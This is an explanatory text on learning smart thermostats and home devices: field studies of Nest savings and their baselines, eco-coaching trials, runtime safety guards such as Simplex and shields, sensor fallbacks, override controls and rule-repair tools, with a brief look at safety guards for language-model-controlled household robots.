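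Some owners changed their behaviour to suit the software. One had adjusted the temperature constantly in the first week because it was fun, and got a schedule that was "all over the map". He erased it and then limited himself to three changes a day. When owners hold back adjustments for fear of confusing the thermostat, its record of what they want is incomplete, which makes its inferences less reliable.

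### A year later

In a 2014 follow-up, *Making Sustainability Sustainable*, Yang, Newman and Forlizzi interviewed 15 people from nine of the same households, 12 to 21 months after they had installed the thermostat. Many could not remember when they had last looked at the schedule. Only two said they still paid attention to the thermostat to save energy.

The researchers asked everyone to look at their schedule and energy history. In four of the nine households, people discovered that the thermostat was not doing what they believed. The man in Arizona had set it to "Away" for a weekend. The Away setting had been about 27 °C since installation, but his usual weekday setting for an empty home was about 29 °C, so pressing "Away" made the air conditioner work harder than on a normal working day. A couple with two thermostats believed that both were adjusting to their needs, but one had no schedule,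 even though its learning function was on.

These owners might never have noticed without the interview. People feel a cold room at once, but wasted energy only adds to a bill that also depends on the weather, electricity prices and everything else in the house. One man said he trusted the thermostat because it was "fancy and it lights up when you put your hand near it", and he had not checked its schedule for about a year.

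### Why learning from comfort need not save energy

People mostly turn a thermostat's dial when they are uncomfortable, and rarely when they are asleep, out, or comfortable at a temperature that costs more than they need to spend. A controller that learns only from dial turns therefore gets plenty of evidence about comfort and little about where it could save money. One early owner found that his learned schedule kept the house warm longer than he would have by hand. Another said that if he woke up freezing, he would turn up the heat from bed with a tablet.

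Suppose an adult in the example home turns the heating in a room up from 19 to 22 °C at ten in the evening and falls asleep, and nobody turns it down until seven. With the heat loss assumed earlier for the nursery, 40 watts per degree, this uses about $40 \times 3 \times 9 = 1{,}080$ watt-hours extra, or 1.1 kWh. If the controller learns the setting, the household pays for that extra heat every night, and nobody gets cold enough to correct it.

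The settings people choose can also overstate how much they care about the temperature. For the 2014 paper, 16 people with ordinary thermostats kept diaries. One woman forgot to turn the heat back up from 18 to 21 °C when she came home, and realised only after her husband remarked on the cold two days running. She concluded that people can tolerate a wider range of temperatures than they think. A controller that learned 21 °C from her usual settings would not have detected this tolerance.

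Nest Labs' *Enhanced Auto-Schedule* (2014) reports that early trials lowered the heating to temperatures that people had never set, and they were unhappy with the result. When the thermostat came with a ready-made schedule, people over-adjusted and wasted more energy than if it had started with none. The company therefore began with a blank schedule and used only temperatures that the owner had selected. This kept the owner in charge, but it also ruled out trying cheaper settings that the household might have accepted.

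Some owners did save energy, mainly by studying the records themselves. One noticed that his air conditioner ran for ten or more hours a day. After he raised the setting by one degree Fahrenheit, the air conditioner ran for six or seven.

### How much energy the thermostats saved

Nest Labs, which sold the thermostat, reported that Auto-Schedule and Auto-Away together saved 19.8% on cooling and 16.2% on heating in peak seasons. Its choice of baseline made the savings look large. The company compared each home with a hypothetical one kept at the household's own 90th-percentile temperature day and night. For heating, that is close to the warmest temperature the household ever chooses.

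Suppose it is 5 °C outside, and heating use is proportional to the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures. A household keeps its home at 19 °C for 16 hours a day and 17 °C for the other eight, an average of 18.3 °C. Against a baseline of a constant 19 °C, its calculated saving is $0.67/14 \approx 4.8\%$, even if it followed the same schedule with its old thermostat. Now suppose the new thermostat learns to heat the home to 21 °C during those 16 hours. The baseline also rises to 21 °C, and the calculated saving grows to 8.3%, although the household is using 10% more heat than before.

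Google Nest (2024), a white paper from the company that now sells the thermostat, accepts much of this criticism. It says the thermostats would appear to save about twice as much when measured against a constant 22 °C as they do in field studies. It relies instead on eight independent American studies from 2014 to 2016, whose savings average 10% for heating and 13% for cooling. It leaves out evaluations of rebate programmes, some of which found low or negative savings, on the grounds that people who buy smart thermostats are also more likely to have a baby, extend their house or buy an electric car. These differences can distort a comparison, but the company also benefits from leaving the evaluations out.

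The field trials vary in design. *Evaluation of the Space Heating and Cooling Energy Savings of Smart Thermostats*, by Parker, Sutherland and Chasar, covers 26 Nest thermostats and two of another make in Florida homes with a full year of earlier measurements. *Can Smart Thermostats Save Energy?*, a summary from their research centre, FSEC, gives the average saving and notes that it varied between homes. Energy Trust, which funds energy efficiency in Oregon, studied 177 homes with heat pumps. *Evaluating the Nest Learning Thermostat* (Park, 2017) reports on four field experiments in Britain that Google sponsored. In *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies* (2022), Brandon, Clapp and colleagues randomly chose which of 1,385 Californian volunteer households to offer a free Honeywell smart thermostat.

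| Source | Homes compared with | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Nest Labs | An imaginary home at a constant temperature | 16.2% of heating, 19.8% of cooling |
| Parker and colleagues | The same homes a year earlier | 9.5% of heating and cooling |
| Energy Trust, first estimate | 299 similar homes | 4.7% of all electricity, or about 12% of heating |
| Park, as Google Nest reports it | A randomly assigned control group | 6% to 7% of heating |
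| Brandon and colleagues | A randomly assigned control group | No significant saving |

These figures are uncertain. In Oregon, the estimated average saving was 781 kWh a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 316 to 1,246 kWh. The British saving may be lower because many homes there already had timers that switched the boiler off at night, which left less for the thermostat to save.

In the Californian trial, electricity use fell by 0.09% and gas use rose by 1.70%, and neither change was statistically significant. The Honeywell thermostat learned only how the house warmed and cooled, so the trial did not test whether a device could learn its owners' preferences. The average scheduled temperatures were in line with government advice, but households overrode them nearly 1.7 times a day, usually with a setting that used more energy. A controller that learned from those overrides would have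 made the wasteful settings permanent.

The trials that found savings tested the whole thermostat, including its app, energy reports and Auto-Away. They are fair evidence that some households save energy by replacing an old thermostat, but not that preference learning causes the savings.

### Suggesting a schedule instead of imposing it

ThermoCoach, a research system from the Universities of Virginia and Michigan, suggested schedules and let people decide whether to use them. In a 12-week trial in the summer of 2014, every home received a Nest thermostat. One group programmed it by hand, another used its Auto-Schedule and Auto-Away features, and a third programmed it by hand but also received ThermoCoach's suggestions.

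For the third group, Bluetooth tags and motion sensors recorded when people were home. After about six weeks, the software emailed each household its current schedule and three alternatives, estimated to save 5%, 7% and 10%, with a note on how each would affect comfort. People could activate a schedule with one click, edit it first or ignore the email.

*How Does Eco-Coaching Help to Save Energy?* (Yang, Pisharoty and colleagues, 2016) reports that homes that received schedule suggestions used 4.7% less energy than those with hand-programmed schedules and 12.4% less than those with automatic ones. Eight of the 13 homes that received suggestions adopted a new schedule. Of the 36 homes in the interview study, 15 had started with one constant temperature. All six of these that received suggestions added an energy-saving period, and none of the other nine did. *ThermoCoach* (Pisharoty, 2014),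 an earlier thesis on the trial, reports that ThermoCoach's schedules cut costs by 5% compared with programmable thermostats, while Nest's raised them by 7%.

With about a dozen homes in a group, a few unusual households could account for much of the difference. The trial also covered a single summer, and its researchers were testing their own system. Unlike Auto-Schedule, ThermoCoach learned from occupancy instead of dial turns and asked before changing anything, and the trial can't show which of these differences mattered more.

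Asking owners for approval caught mistakes that the sensors could not have revealed. The software treated a home as empty when only pets were there, and it suggested letting one with rabbits reach about 31 °C, which the owner rejected. A woman having hot flushes "vetoed" a warmer night. But people also approved schedules without realising what was in them. One woman accepted a schedule with a setting of about 28 °C and then kept turning it down by hand, unaware that it was part of the schedule she had chosen. In another home, an error stopped the new schedule from taking effect, and nobody noticed until the final interview.

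### Households that keep the defaults

ThermoCoach emailed people who had agreed to take part in a study, but most owners may never touch their schedule. In *Who Programs Their Thermostat and How?* (2026), Méndez, Meier and colleagues analysed records from 2017 to 2025 for 1,263 Californian thermostats made by ecobee, a competitor of Nest. The owners had agreed to share their data.

A "passive default" group, 63.4% of the households, used only the factory schedules called Home, Sleep and Away, whose temperatures differed little. The group's settings did not drift over the years, and they did not detectably change when the 2020 pandemic suddenly kept many people at home all day. Another 29.5% of households added their own schedules, with names such as "movie time" or "save power". Having more schedules did not by itself predict how long the heating or cooling ran.

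The groups depend heavily on these names, which can mislead. A small group of 40 households also kept the three factory names, but set the heating to about 18 °C when home, 16 °C when asleep and 14 °C when away, and ran it far less. The data come from one maker and over-represent larger, newer and wealthier homes. The researchers preferred thermostats with the longest and most complete records, which may favour settled households. The 63.4% is therefore a rough estimate of how common passive owners are.

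These results fit the frequent overrides in the Honeywell trial, because people can change the temperature every day without opening the schedule. So many households keep the factory schedule that Méndez and colleagues estimate changing it could affect about 2.2 million Californian homes.

### What newer thermostats do differently

In 2014, Nest Labs redesigned Auto-Schedule to also use the room temperature, whether anyone was home and how long the owner had left the controls alone, which the company treated as a sign of satisfaction. In a six-week trial, people with the new version adjusted the temperature 8% less often and edited the schedule 31% less often than people with the old one. The company took this as evidence of a better fit, although some people may have given up on making changes. The participants' opinions were weak evidence, because the company had told everyone that they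 were getting the new version, and 36% of those who still had the old one said they preferred the new one.

A separate feature, Seasonal Savings, makes the kind of change that Nest Labs had ruled out for Auto-Schedule. The company launched it through energy companies in 2013, and Google Nest has offered it to all customers since 2020. At the start of each heating and cooling season, the feature shifts the schedule in small steps over a few weeks towards temperatures that use less energy. Owners have to opt in, and the thermostat can stop or reverse the changes if dial turns suggest discomfort. Google Nest reports average savings of 4.1% on heating and 3.3% on cooling from dozens of randomised trials, which targeted 1.9 million thermostats between 2017 and 2020. This is much stronger evidence than the company had for Auto-Schedule, but the trials measured how long the equipment ran, not how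 comfortable people were.

Detecting an empty home still depends partly on the owner. Google's help page *Improve energy savings with your Nest thermostat* warns people not to choose extreme temperatures for an empty home if they have pets, plants or delicate belongings. Some smart thermostats also use the location of people's phones. This would have helped the man in Arizona, but it would not help a baby or a rabbit, because they don't carry phones.

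### What carries over to other devices

Several of the early complaints may be specific to one product. A single wall-mounted motion sensor, a two-hour timeout and a schedule that copied a week of playful adjustments are design choices that another maker could avoid. The savings figures don't generalize either, since they depend on the climate, the old thermostat and how people used it.

Any device that learns only from its controls should have the same trouble telling a visit from a habit. A bed that adjusts its firmness, for example, could mistake a week of back pain for a lasting preference. People will probably also stop checking other devices once the novelty wears off, and then they will correct only the mistakes they can feel. With a thermostat, the mistakes they miss mostly cost money. But a lock that learned to stay open on the afternoons when a grandmother visited could keep doing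 so after the visits stopped, without anyone in the house feeling a difference.

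## Limiting the learned controller while it runs

Households correct only the mistakes they notice, and they would notice a scorched blanket too late. To prevent scorching, a maker can add a runtime guard. This simple, separately checked component blocks or replaces the learned controller's unsafe commands before they reach the heater.

Training the controller with a penalty, subtracted from its reward whenever the casing gets too hot, discourages overheating but doesn't prevent it. The controller can still overheat the casing if it estimates that the reward gained elsewhere will exceed the penalty, or if its estimates are wrong in a situation that its training didn't include. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of heating and cooling control, points out that penalties give no hard guarantee at each decision. One remedy it lists is a layer that replaces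 each forbidden command with the nearest permitted one.

### A proven controller in reserve

In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha described a design called Simplex in a paper entitled *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. In the nursery it would work like this:

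1. The learned scheduler normally controls the heater. It may perform very well, but nobody has proved it safe.
2. A plain thermostat set to 18 °C waits in reserve. It uses more energy, but an engineer can check every line of it.
3. Before each command takes effect, a switch checks whether the thermostat could still keep the nursery above 16 °C afterwards. If not, the thermostat takes over.
4. When the room is back at, say, 17.5 °C, the switch returns control to the scheduler.

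In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the principle with a program that sorts a list. The system runs a fast, unproven method and checks that the items are in order and that none has changed. If the check fails or time runs out, it uses a slow, proven method instead. Nobody can check a heating command this way, because it has no single right answer. Simplex therefore rejects any command that might take the system into a state the simple controller can't handle, and accepts all others, including some poor ones. Sha's real example is the Boeing 777, whose modern flight software should keep the aircraft within the range that a second controller, based on the older 747's, can handle.

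The same design can limit the effect of what people do. Sha also describes a hospital pump that gives patients more painkiller when they press a button and must remain safe however often they press it. Likewise, the nursery's 24 °C limit applies wherever the adults set the dial.

A maker could instead write several complex controllers and let them vote. *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of University of Illinois course slides based on Sha's, argues that this leaves too little effort for each one. The slides assume that a program runs without failure for a time $t$ with probability $e^{-kCt/E}$, where $C$ is its complexity, $E$ is the effort put into it and $k$ is a constant. A program that fails once in ten years on average then has a 90% chance of running for a year without failure. If the same total effort is divided among three versions and the majority wins, the chance falls to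 83%. If it is split equally between the original program and a backup a tenth as complex, the chance that at least one of them works is 99.6%. These figures come from an assumed formula, not from measurements, and the last one also requires independent failures and a switch that always detects them.

It is difficult to work out when the simple controller can still recover. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that engineers have to design the switching rule for each use. Suppose, as before, that the nursery heater supplies 1,000 watts and the room loses 40 watts per degree. The heater can then keep the room at most 25 degrees warmer than the air outside. At 0 °C outside, it has more than enough power to hold the room at 16 °C. Below −9 °C, it cannot hold that temperature indefinitely, however early the thermostat takes over. The guarantee therefore depends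 on the climate and the insulation as well as the software.

### Removing unsafe commands one at a time

A shield replaces single commands rather than handing the heater to another controller, as Simplex does. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) starts from a property in temporal logic, like the one about the window and the rain. The engineer adds a rough model of what could happen after each command. The model must include every event that can occur, but it may also include some that never do.

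A program then treats the problem as a game in which the surroundings always make the worst possible move. It finds every state from which the controller can avoid ever breaking the property. While the device runs, the shield permits only commands that are certain to keep the device in those states. The shield can either give the learner a list of permitted commands to choose from or replace the learner's choice if it isn't permitted.

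Their example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. The valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second when open, and must stay open for at least three seconds to limit wear. If nobody draws any water in that time, the tank gains up to 6 litres. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. The game has 602 states, and the program built the shield in under a second. Knox, which checks routines before they run, could not have found this limit, because its model covers only changes that commands cause.

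In the experiments, learners with a shield never broke the property, and in most cases they also learned faster. But because the shield always replaces unsafe commands, the learner may keep proposing them after training, so the maker cannot remove the shield later.

| | Simplex | Shield |
|---|---|---|
| What takes over | A complete second controller, until the danger has passed | A different command, for one step |
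| What the maker must know about the home | The states from which the second controller can recover | The worst that each command could lead to |
| What the maker must build | A controller simple enough to prove safe | A model small enough for a program to search |
| What defeats it | A hand-over that comes too late | An event that the model leaves out |

The last row applies to the tank too. If a faulty valve let in 3 litres a second, opening it at 93 litres could take the level to 102. Alshiekh and colleagues' proof doesn't cover this case, because their method counts the game as won whenever the real surroundings behave differently from the model.

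Another approach is to prove that the learned controller itself is safe. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*, Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues (2026) trained a heating and cooling policy in simulation, then used a bound on how sharply its commands can change to certify that it keeps to its temperature limits, with a margin of 2.003 °C. The certificate applies only to that trained policy, so the maker would need to recertify it after each retraining.

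### Where to set the cut-off

The hazard table cut the heater's power when the casing reached its rated maximum. That is too late, because the surface goes on warming while the guard responds. Suppose the limit is 60 °C, the surface warms by 2 °C a minute, sensing and switching take 1.5 minutes, and the sensor can be wrong by up to 1 °C. The guard then has to cut the power at

$$T_{\text{cut}} = T_{\max} - r\,d - e = 60 - 2 \times 1.5 - 1 = 56\ ^\circ\text{C}$$

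where $r$ is the warming rate, $d$ is the delay and $e$ is the sensor error. In the worst case, the sensor reads 56 °C when the surface is at 57 °C, and the surface gains another 3 °C before the power goes off. It reaches 60 °C exactly. If heat stored inside the panel keeps warming the surface after that, the delay has to include this time as well.

The calculation is only as accurate as the warming rate it uses. An engineer might measure 2 °C a minute on an uncovered panel, but a blanket that traps the heat could raise the rate to 4 °C a minute. The surface would then reach $57 + 4 \times 1.5 = 63$ °C, even though the sensor, the software and the switch all worked as designed. Testing more uncovered panels would not reveal the mistake.

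Lowering the cut-off to 53 °C would allow for the blanket, but it could create another hazard. If the panel normally runs at 54 °C on the coldest nights, the guard would switch it off when the nursery needs heat, and an adult would have to get up and reset it. A faster response is better, because with a delay of half a minute the cut-off could be 57 °C even at the higher rate.

The guard could also estimate the warming rate from its own readings. But if two readings a minute apart are wrong by 1 °C in opposite directions, the estimate is off by 2 °C a minute, which is as large as the rate the engineer originally measured. Averaging over several minutes reduces the error but adds delay.

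### Keeping the guard independent

A guard helps only if it still works when a fault misleads the learned controller. Sha requires that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple part, and that the simple part always runs on time. One way to do this is to put the simple part on a separate chip with its logic wired into the circuits, so that it keeps working if the main operating system crashes.

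But a separate processor doesn't help if both layers read the same sensor. Suppose the casing sensor comes loose and reads 45 °C while the surface is at 65 °C. The scheduler keeps heating, and the guard correctly compares 45 with 56 and leaves the power on. A second sensor on the casing would detect the error.

Two sensors of the same type can still fail together, for example because they came from the same bad batch. If each fails once in a thousand years and the failures are unrelated, about one home in a million loses both in the same year. If 5% of failures affect both sensors at once, about one home in 20,000 does, or five a year among 100,000.

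A mechanical thermal cut-out shares few causes of failure with the learned controller. In a common type, a metal disc bends when it gets hot and pushes the electrical contacts apart, so the cut-out needs no software or power supply. However, it trips at a fixed temperature, responds slowly, and can enforce only an upper limit.

Separate sensors also disagree. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) reports the 30-day heating trial mentioned earlier, in an occupied house in Indiana. The learning controller measured the temperature of the air returning to the heat pump, while the thermostat that carried out its commands used its own sensor elsewhere. The thermostat often stopped the heating sooner than the controller had planned, and the controller learned from the misleading results. The maker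 of a guard has to decide in advance which sensor the guard should act on. The cautious rules are to cut the power if either sensor reads above the upper limit and to heat if either reads below the lower limit. If one reads 15 °C and the other 25 °C, these rules conflict, and the only sensible response is to treat both sensors as suspect.

### What the device does when something is missing

A specification needs to describe the device's fallback, its behaviour when a sensor, a connection or its learned model fails, as carefully as it describes normal operation. For the nursery, the maker might specify the following.

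| What is missing | What the heating does |
|---|---|
| The home network or the maker's server | A thermostat in the home holds the dial's setting, and remote instructions expire |
| The clock, after a power cut | It ignores the schedule and holds 19 °C day and night |
| The nursery's main sensor | It holds 18 °C using the guard's sensor, and flashes the light |
| Both nursery sensors | It heats at a fixed 400 watts and sounds an alarm |

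Many devices instead repeat their last command until the connection returns, which can be the worst choice for a heater. When it is 0 °C outside, a 1,000-watt heater keeps the nursery at 18 °C by switching fully on and off, running 72% of the time. Either command is harmless if the controller replaces it a minute later, but not if it stays in force for hours. If the connection fails while the heater is off, the room cools to 16 °C in about two hours and twenty minutes. If it fails while the heater is on during a mild night, at 10 °C outside, the room passes 24 °C in under nine hours.

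Holding the last setpoint is much safer, because a local thermostat keeps measuring the room. But the last setpoint may have been temporary. If the energy supplier lowers it for an hour and the connection then fails, the instruction to raise it again never arrives. Each remote instruction should therefore carry a time limit that the device counts down itself. A later section describes a 2025 outage that showed owners of internet-connected Eight Sleep beds how much their beds depended on a distant server.

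The 400 watts in the last row is a compromise. No fixed power is safe for a week, but this one slows the cooling. When it is 0 °C outside and the heater is off, the nursery cools from 18 to 16 °C in two hours and twenty minutes. At 400 watts it takes nearly six hours, and the alarm has to wake someone within that time.

A sensor that keeps sending an old reading is harder to detect than one that stops sending readings. The controller could treat the sensor as failed if the reading doesn't change after the heater has run for an hour. Crenshaw applied a similar principle to small laboratory cars that sometimes collided because a camera system misjudged their positions. The revised system also reported a confidence level for each position, and the cars stopped when it was low. Stopping was safe for those cars, but a nursery heater needs a different response when its sensor reading is uncertain.

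Failures of this kind are common enough to plan for. In the Indiana trial, faults in the thermostat's internet connection or in the measurements interrupted the learning controller five times in a month, for about seven days in total. The researchers warn that a lost command can also corrupt learning. If the log records that the heating came on when it didn't, the controller may learn that heating has little effect. They recommend reading the setpoint back from the thermostat before learning from the result. A controller behind a guard also needs a record of the command that was actually applied, because otherwise it will attribute the effect of the replacement command to its own.

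### What guards have cost in recent trials

How much a guard worsens a controller's other results depends on what it enforces. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Building Heating Control and Demand-side Flexibility* (Jüni, Montazeri and colleagues, 2026) simulated a Swiss bedroom whose controller had to keep within energy limits requested by the grid operator. The learned controller missed some requests on its own, but met them all with a guard that spread the remaining energy over the remaining time. Over a simulated month, the guard raised energy use from 63.68 to 69.02 kWh and the cost from 18.07 to 19.42 Swiss francs. It also raised discomfort, measured by how long and how far the temperature was outside the comfort range, by 3%.

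This guard protected the grid but not the people in the room. In very cold weather the requests made their discomfort worse, and the researchers suggest that grid operators may need to make fewer requests at such times. In the example home, the nursery's 16 °C limit would have to take priority over this kind of guard.

A guard can also hide a bad controller. *Who Earns the Safety?* (Wang, 2026) tested six learned heating policies in simulated buildings. One protective layer corrected commands that would take the temperature out of the comfort range, and a second kept commands close to those in past records. For one policy, the second layer accounted for 85% of the total correction. Removing that layer raised another policy's simulated energy use from about 590 kWh to a physically absurd 2.6 million kWh.

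Wang's results also show that protective layers can worsen predicted comfort. The two layers increased the predicted violation of the comfort range for all six policies, in one case from 0.043 to 0.305. Wang doesn't explain the increase, but the second layer is the likely cause, since it favours familiar commands even when they suit the room less well.

A strict guard can make a home robot less useful. *ProbGuard* (2025) describes software that estimates the probability that a robot will stay safe, for example by not leaving the kitchen with the stove on, and steps in when the estimate falls below a threshold. The tests used a simulated household robot controlled by a language model.

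| What the guard does | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stops the robot below 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stops the robot below 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stops the robot below 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stops the robot below 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warns the robot below 0.9 and lets it plan again | 14.07% | 47.74% |

The strictest guard prevented nearly all unsafe runs, but the robot then completed only about one task in ten. Warnings preserved most of the robot's usefulness but left more than five times as many unsafe runs. In separate tests with a simulated car, the software raised false alarms on none of the safe drives at a threshold of 0.3, 75% of them at 0.5, and all of them at 0.7. It had learned from only 30 recorded runs per task or scenario, fewer than its mathematical guarantee requires.

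Other robot guards need fewer resources because they check simpler facts. The one in *SAGE* (2026) blocks steps that cannot work, such as putting an object into a closed cupboard. Across four language models and 38 tasks, it stopped 206 such steps. It raised the step success rate by 10.7 percentage points for the planner with no other checks, but made no significant difference for planners that already made fewer mistakes.

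Some performance is lost because the controller and the guard keep reversing each other's actions. If the scheduler turns the heater off every time it regains control, the thermostat soon has to take over again, and the two can alternate all night. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) calls this "chattering". It also proves that a learner trained behind a guard can eventually perform as well as one trained with the limits in mind from the start. The loss is therefore avoidable, but the proof concerns the end of training, and a household has to use the heater while the scheduler is still learning.

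### Hazards that nobody listed

The usual objection to guards is that they enforce only the limits someone thought to write. In the Indiana trial, occupants reported discomfort even though a hard rule prohibited setpoints below 17 °C. The learning controller cut the heat pump's energy use by an estimated 20.9% compared with a constant setpoint, but by only 8.0% after the researchers allowed for the cooler house. Much of the saving came from lower temperatures that the rule permitted.

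The objection is serious for robots, because a robot can combine objects and actions in far more ways than anyone can list. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) tested several guards on 230 tasks. Guards with fixed constraints approved 26% to 39% of the unsafe commands. Guards based on language models approved none, but held back too many safe commands to be practical. The paper's own system combines a library of hazards with a way of extending it. It approved no unsafe commands and 92.8% of the safe ones, though a benchmark can contain only hazards its designers thought of.

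A panel heater can do much less. It can only be on or off, and nearly all the physical harm it can cause involves heat, cold or electricity. Because a limit works whatever the cause of the harm, the list of limits is short enough to check, though it may be incomplete. A scheduler could stay within every temperature limit while switching the heater hundreds of times a night, which would wear out the switch and might wake the baby. Alshiekh and colleagues' tank has a rule against rapid switching because someone foresaw the wear on the valve.

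Instead of listing hazards, a maker could permit only commands that resemble past safe ones, as Wang's second layer did. This would probably stop the rapid switching. But it might also stop the scheduler from heating all night during the coldest week in twenty years, because the records contain no such week.

Even a limit on the right quantity can miss the danger if the sensor is in the wrong place. If a blanket covers the left half of the panel and the casing sensor is on the right, the covered half could pass 60 °C while the sensor reads 50 °C. A second sensor beside the first would give the same reading. A heat-sensitive tube along the whole length of the panel would detect the overheating, but a maker would think to fit one only if they had foreseen that a blanket might cover part of the panel.

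## Correcting the device and seeing what it is doing

A runtime guard deals with the few outcomes that could injure someone or damage the home. Milder mistakes, such as a living room at 17 °C on an evening when friends come to dinner, stay within the guard's limits, so they continue until somebody corrects them. In the example home, people correct the heating with a dial and a button, and a single light has to show them whether the correction worked.

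### Four meanings of an override

Suppose an adult turns the dial from 19 to 22 °C at ten in the evening. The adult may just want the new setting applied now. A guest may be staying until Sunday, so the new setting should last until then. The household may have decided that 19 °C is too cold and want the usual evening setting changed. Or the adult may be tired of the scheduler and want it to stop controlling the heating altogether.

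A thermostat can mishandle even a simple correction. One owner in Yang and Newman's study called the Nest "arrogant" because it would not stay at the temperature the owner had just chosen for the evening.

The dial and button can express all four meanings if the maker gives each its own gesture.

| What the person wants | What they do | What the heating does | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
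| Obey now | Turn the dial | Holds the dial's setting | 12 hours |
| Obey until a stated time | Turn the dial, then press the button once for each day | Holds the dial's setting | That number of days |
| Change the habit | Turn the dial, then hold the button down for three seconds | Writes the setting into the schedule for that time of day | Until someone changes it |
| Stop deciding | Press the button without touching the dial | Switches off the learned scheduler, and a plain thermostat holds the dial's setting | Until someone presses again |

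A change made by turning without pressing lasts for the default 12 hours. That covers any single night, so heat turned up for a sick baby at 10 p.m. doesn't drop at 2 a.m. The default also limits the energy wasted if someone forgets to turn the heat back down. At the nursery's rate of heat loss, three extra degrees for 12 hours use about 1.4 kWh.

"Stop deciding" leaves the heating on, within the guard's limits, because a nursery needs heat in winter. If a panel smells of burning, an adult has to cut its power, so each panel also needs a mains switch that no software can reverse.

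By default, the heating returns to its schedule after 12 hours, but the dial still points to 22, so the light has to show which one the heating is following. The light is steady when the heating follows the dial, off when it follows the schedule, and flashing when something is wrong. When someone presses the button to set a longer stay, the light blinks the number of days and then stays on. An adult who comes home to a steady light knows that somebody has set the heating by hand, but not who or why.

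This scheme has several problems. Someone who turns the dial and then presses the button in annoyance, meaning "stop", gets a one-day hold. Users can't specify a room with any gesture. Few people will remember the three-second press, and a guest will know only how to turn the dial, which is a good reason to make a plain turn temporary.

### Exception flagging and two related proposals

Yang and Newman suggested the opposite default, exception flagging, in which the device learns from everything people do except the actions they flag. They wanted to keep the appeal of a thermostat that learns without effort from the household, and they doubted that people would sit through a training period or regularly review its decisions. But they doubted that people could always recognise an exception at the time. When a daughter visits, for example, her family may not know whether she will stay for a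 week or for the summer. Flagging might be easier afterwards, but Yang and Newman didn't know when or how a device should ask.

The better default depends on what happens when people forget to press the button. Under the proportions assumed in the earlier inference calculation, two of every ten first-time turns of the dial reflect lasting preferences and eight are exceptions. If people remember the button half the time, a device that learns by default will make four unwanted changes to its schedule, while one that discards by default will miss one wanted change. After a missed change, somebody has to turn the dial again the next evening, but an unwanted change can last for months before anyone looks at the schedule.

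Forgetting by default also has a drawback, because the device learns nothing from a household that never uses the button. The maker could have the device count repeated turns as well, and change the schedule only once they have continued for longer than a typical visit.

Correcting what a device has recorded can also confuse people. One owner deleted the temporary changes that his Nest thermostat had stored in its schedule. As far as he could tell, the thermostat then stopped learning, and he concluded that this was probably his fault.

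Yang and Newman's second proposal, incidental intelligibility, addresses that kind of confusion. One owner wondered whether changing the temperature every hour would confuse the thermostat, and another couldn't tell whether it had finished learning. Owners wanted to understand the thermostat only when something had gone wrong, so Yang and Newman proposed giving explanations in small pieces, as part of what people are already doing. In the example home, the light goes out at the end of a three-second press because the schedule now contains the dial's setting. A person who came only to change the temperature also learns that the schedule has changed.

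Their third proposal, constrained engagement, is to ask owners for some of the thoughtful input a learning device needs but keep the demand small, since a home might eventually contain dozens of such devices. They thought Nest had mostly got this right, because its app and energy history were pleasant enough that people used them.

The ThermoCoach trial came closest to testing constrained engagement, since households had to do little more than click on an emailed schedule. In *Reef*, Huang, Liang and colleagues (2017) explored extending the same coaching to temperatures as well as schedules. Neither system had a button for marking exceptions. The most useful evidence on flagging mistakes afterwards comes from research on trigger-action rules.

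### Repairing rules from people's complaints

*Helping Users Debug Trigger-Action Programs* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) presents software, named TapDebug in Zhang's thesis, that repairs a rule from examples of its misbehaviour. The person picks a device and an action, such as opening the bedroom blind, and indicates whether it happens too often or not often enough. The software also needs to know when the mistake occurred, and it can find this out in two ways:

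- With explicit feedback, the person looks at a timeline of recent events and clicks on the moments when the device should have acted differently.
- With implicit feedback, the software works out the moments from what people did by hand. If someone closes the blind within a minute of its opening automatically, the opening counts as a mistake.

The software then searches for small changes to the rules, such as an added condition, that would have prevented most of the mistakes. It ranks these changes by how many mistakes they fix and how little else they alter. It then shows what each would have done in the recorded history, and the person chooses one.

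Thirty people tested the software in a simulated house, over 84 hours in total. Each had to repair five faulty sets of rules. Ten people repaired them by hand, ten gave explicit feedback and ten relied on implicit feedback.

| Fault | Did people notice at once? | Did explicit feedback help? | Did implicit feedback help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A light turns on when the room is already bright | Yes | Yes | Yes |
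| A blind opens when it is dark outside | Yes | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| A light turns on too late in winter | Yes | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| A garage door sometimes stays open | No | Yes | No significant difference |
| An entrance gate sometimes stays open at night | No | Yes | No significant difference |

The ten people working by hand did badly. For every fault except the winter light, which needed only a new time, at most two of them made a completely correct repair. In 21 of their 50 sessions they misunderstood how the parts of a rule fit together, and all 21 sessions failed.

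The last two rows matter most for a heater. The people in the simulated house were asleep or away when the door and gate stayed open, so they took no manual action that could reveal the mistake. Explicit feedback still worked because they could check the timeline later. The example home has no timeline, so it can rely only on implicit feedback, which fails at night.

The inference is even harder with heating. People notice immediately when a blind opens at the wrong moment, but a room with the 20-hour time constant used earlier takes more than two hours to cool from 19 to 17 °C when it is 0 °C outside. By the time someone turns the dial, the decision that made the room cold is far outside a one-minute window. The controller would have to use its model of the room to identify that decision, and the model may itself be wrong.

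People may not choose the correct repair even when the software offers it. Both versions of the software generated the right change for the window blind, but only 50% to 60% of participants picked it from the list. The researchers also encouraged participants to undo wrong actions by hand, which favoured implicit feedback because real households may just put up with those actions.

### Pushing a robot in the right direction

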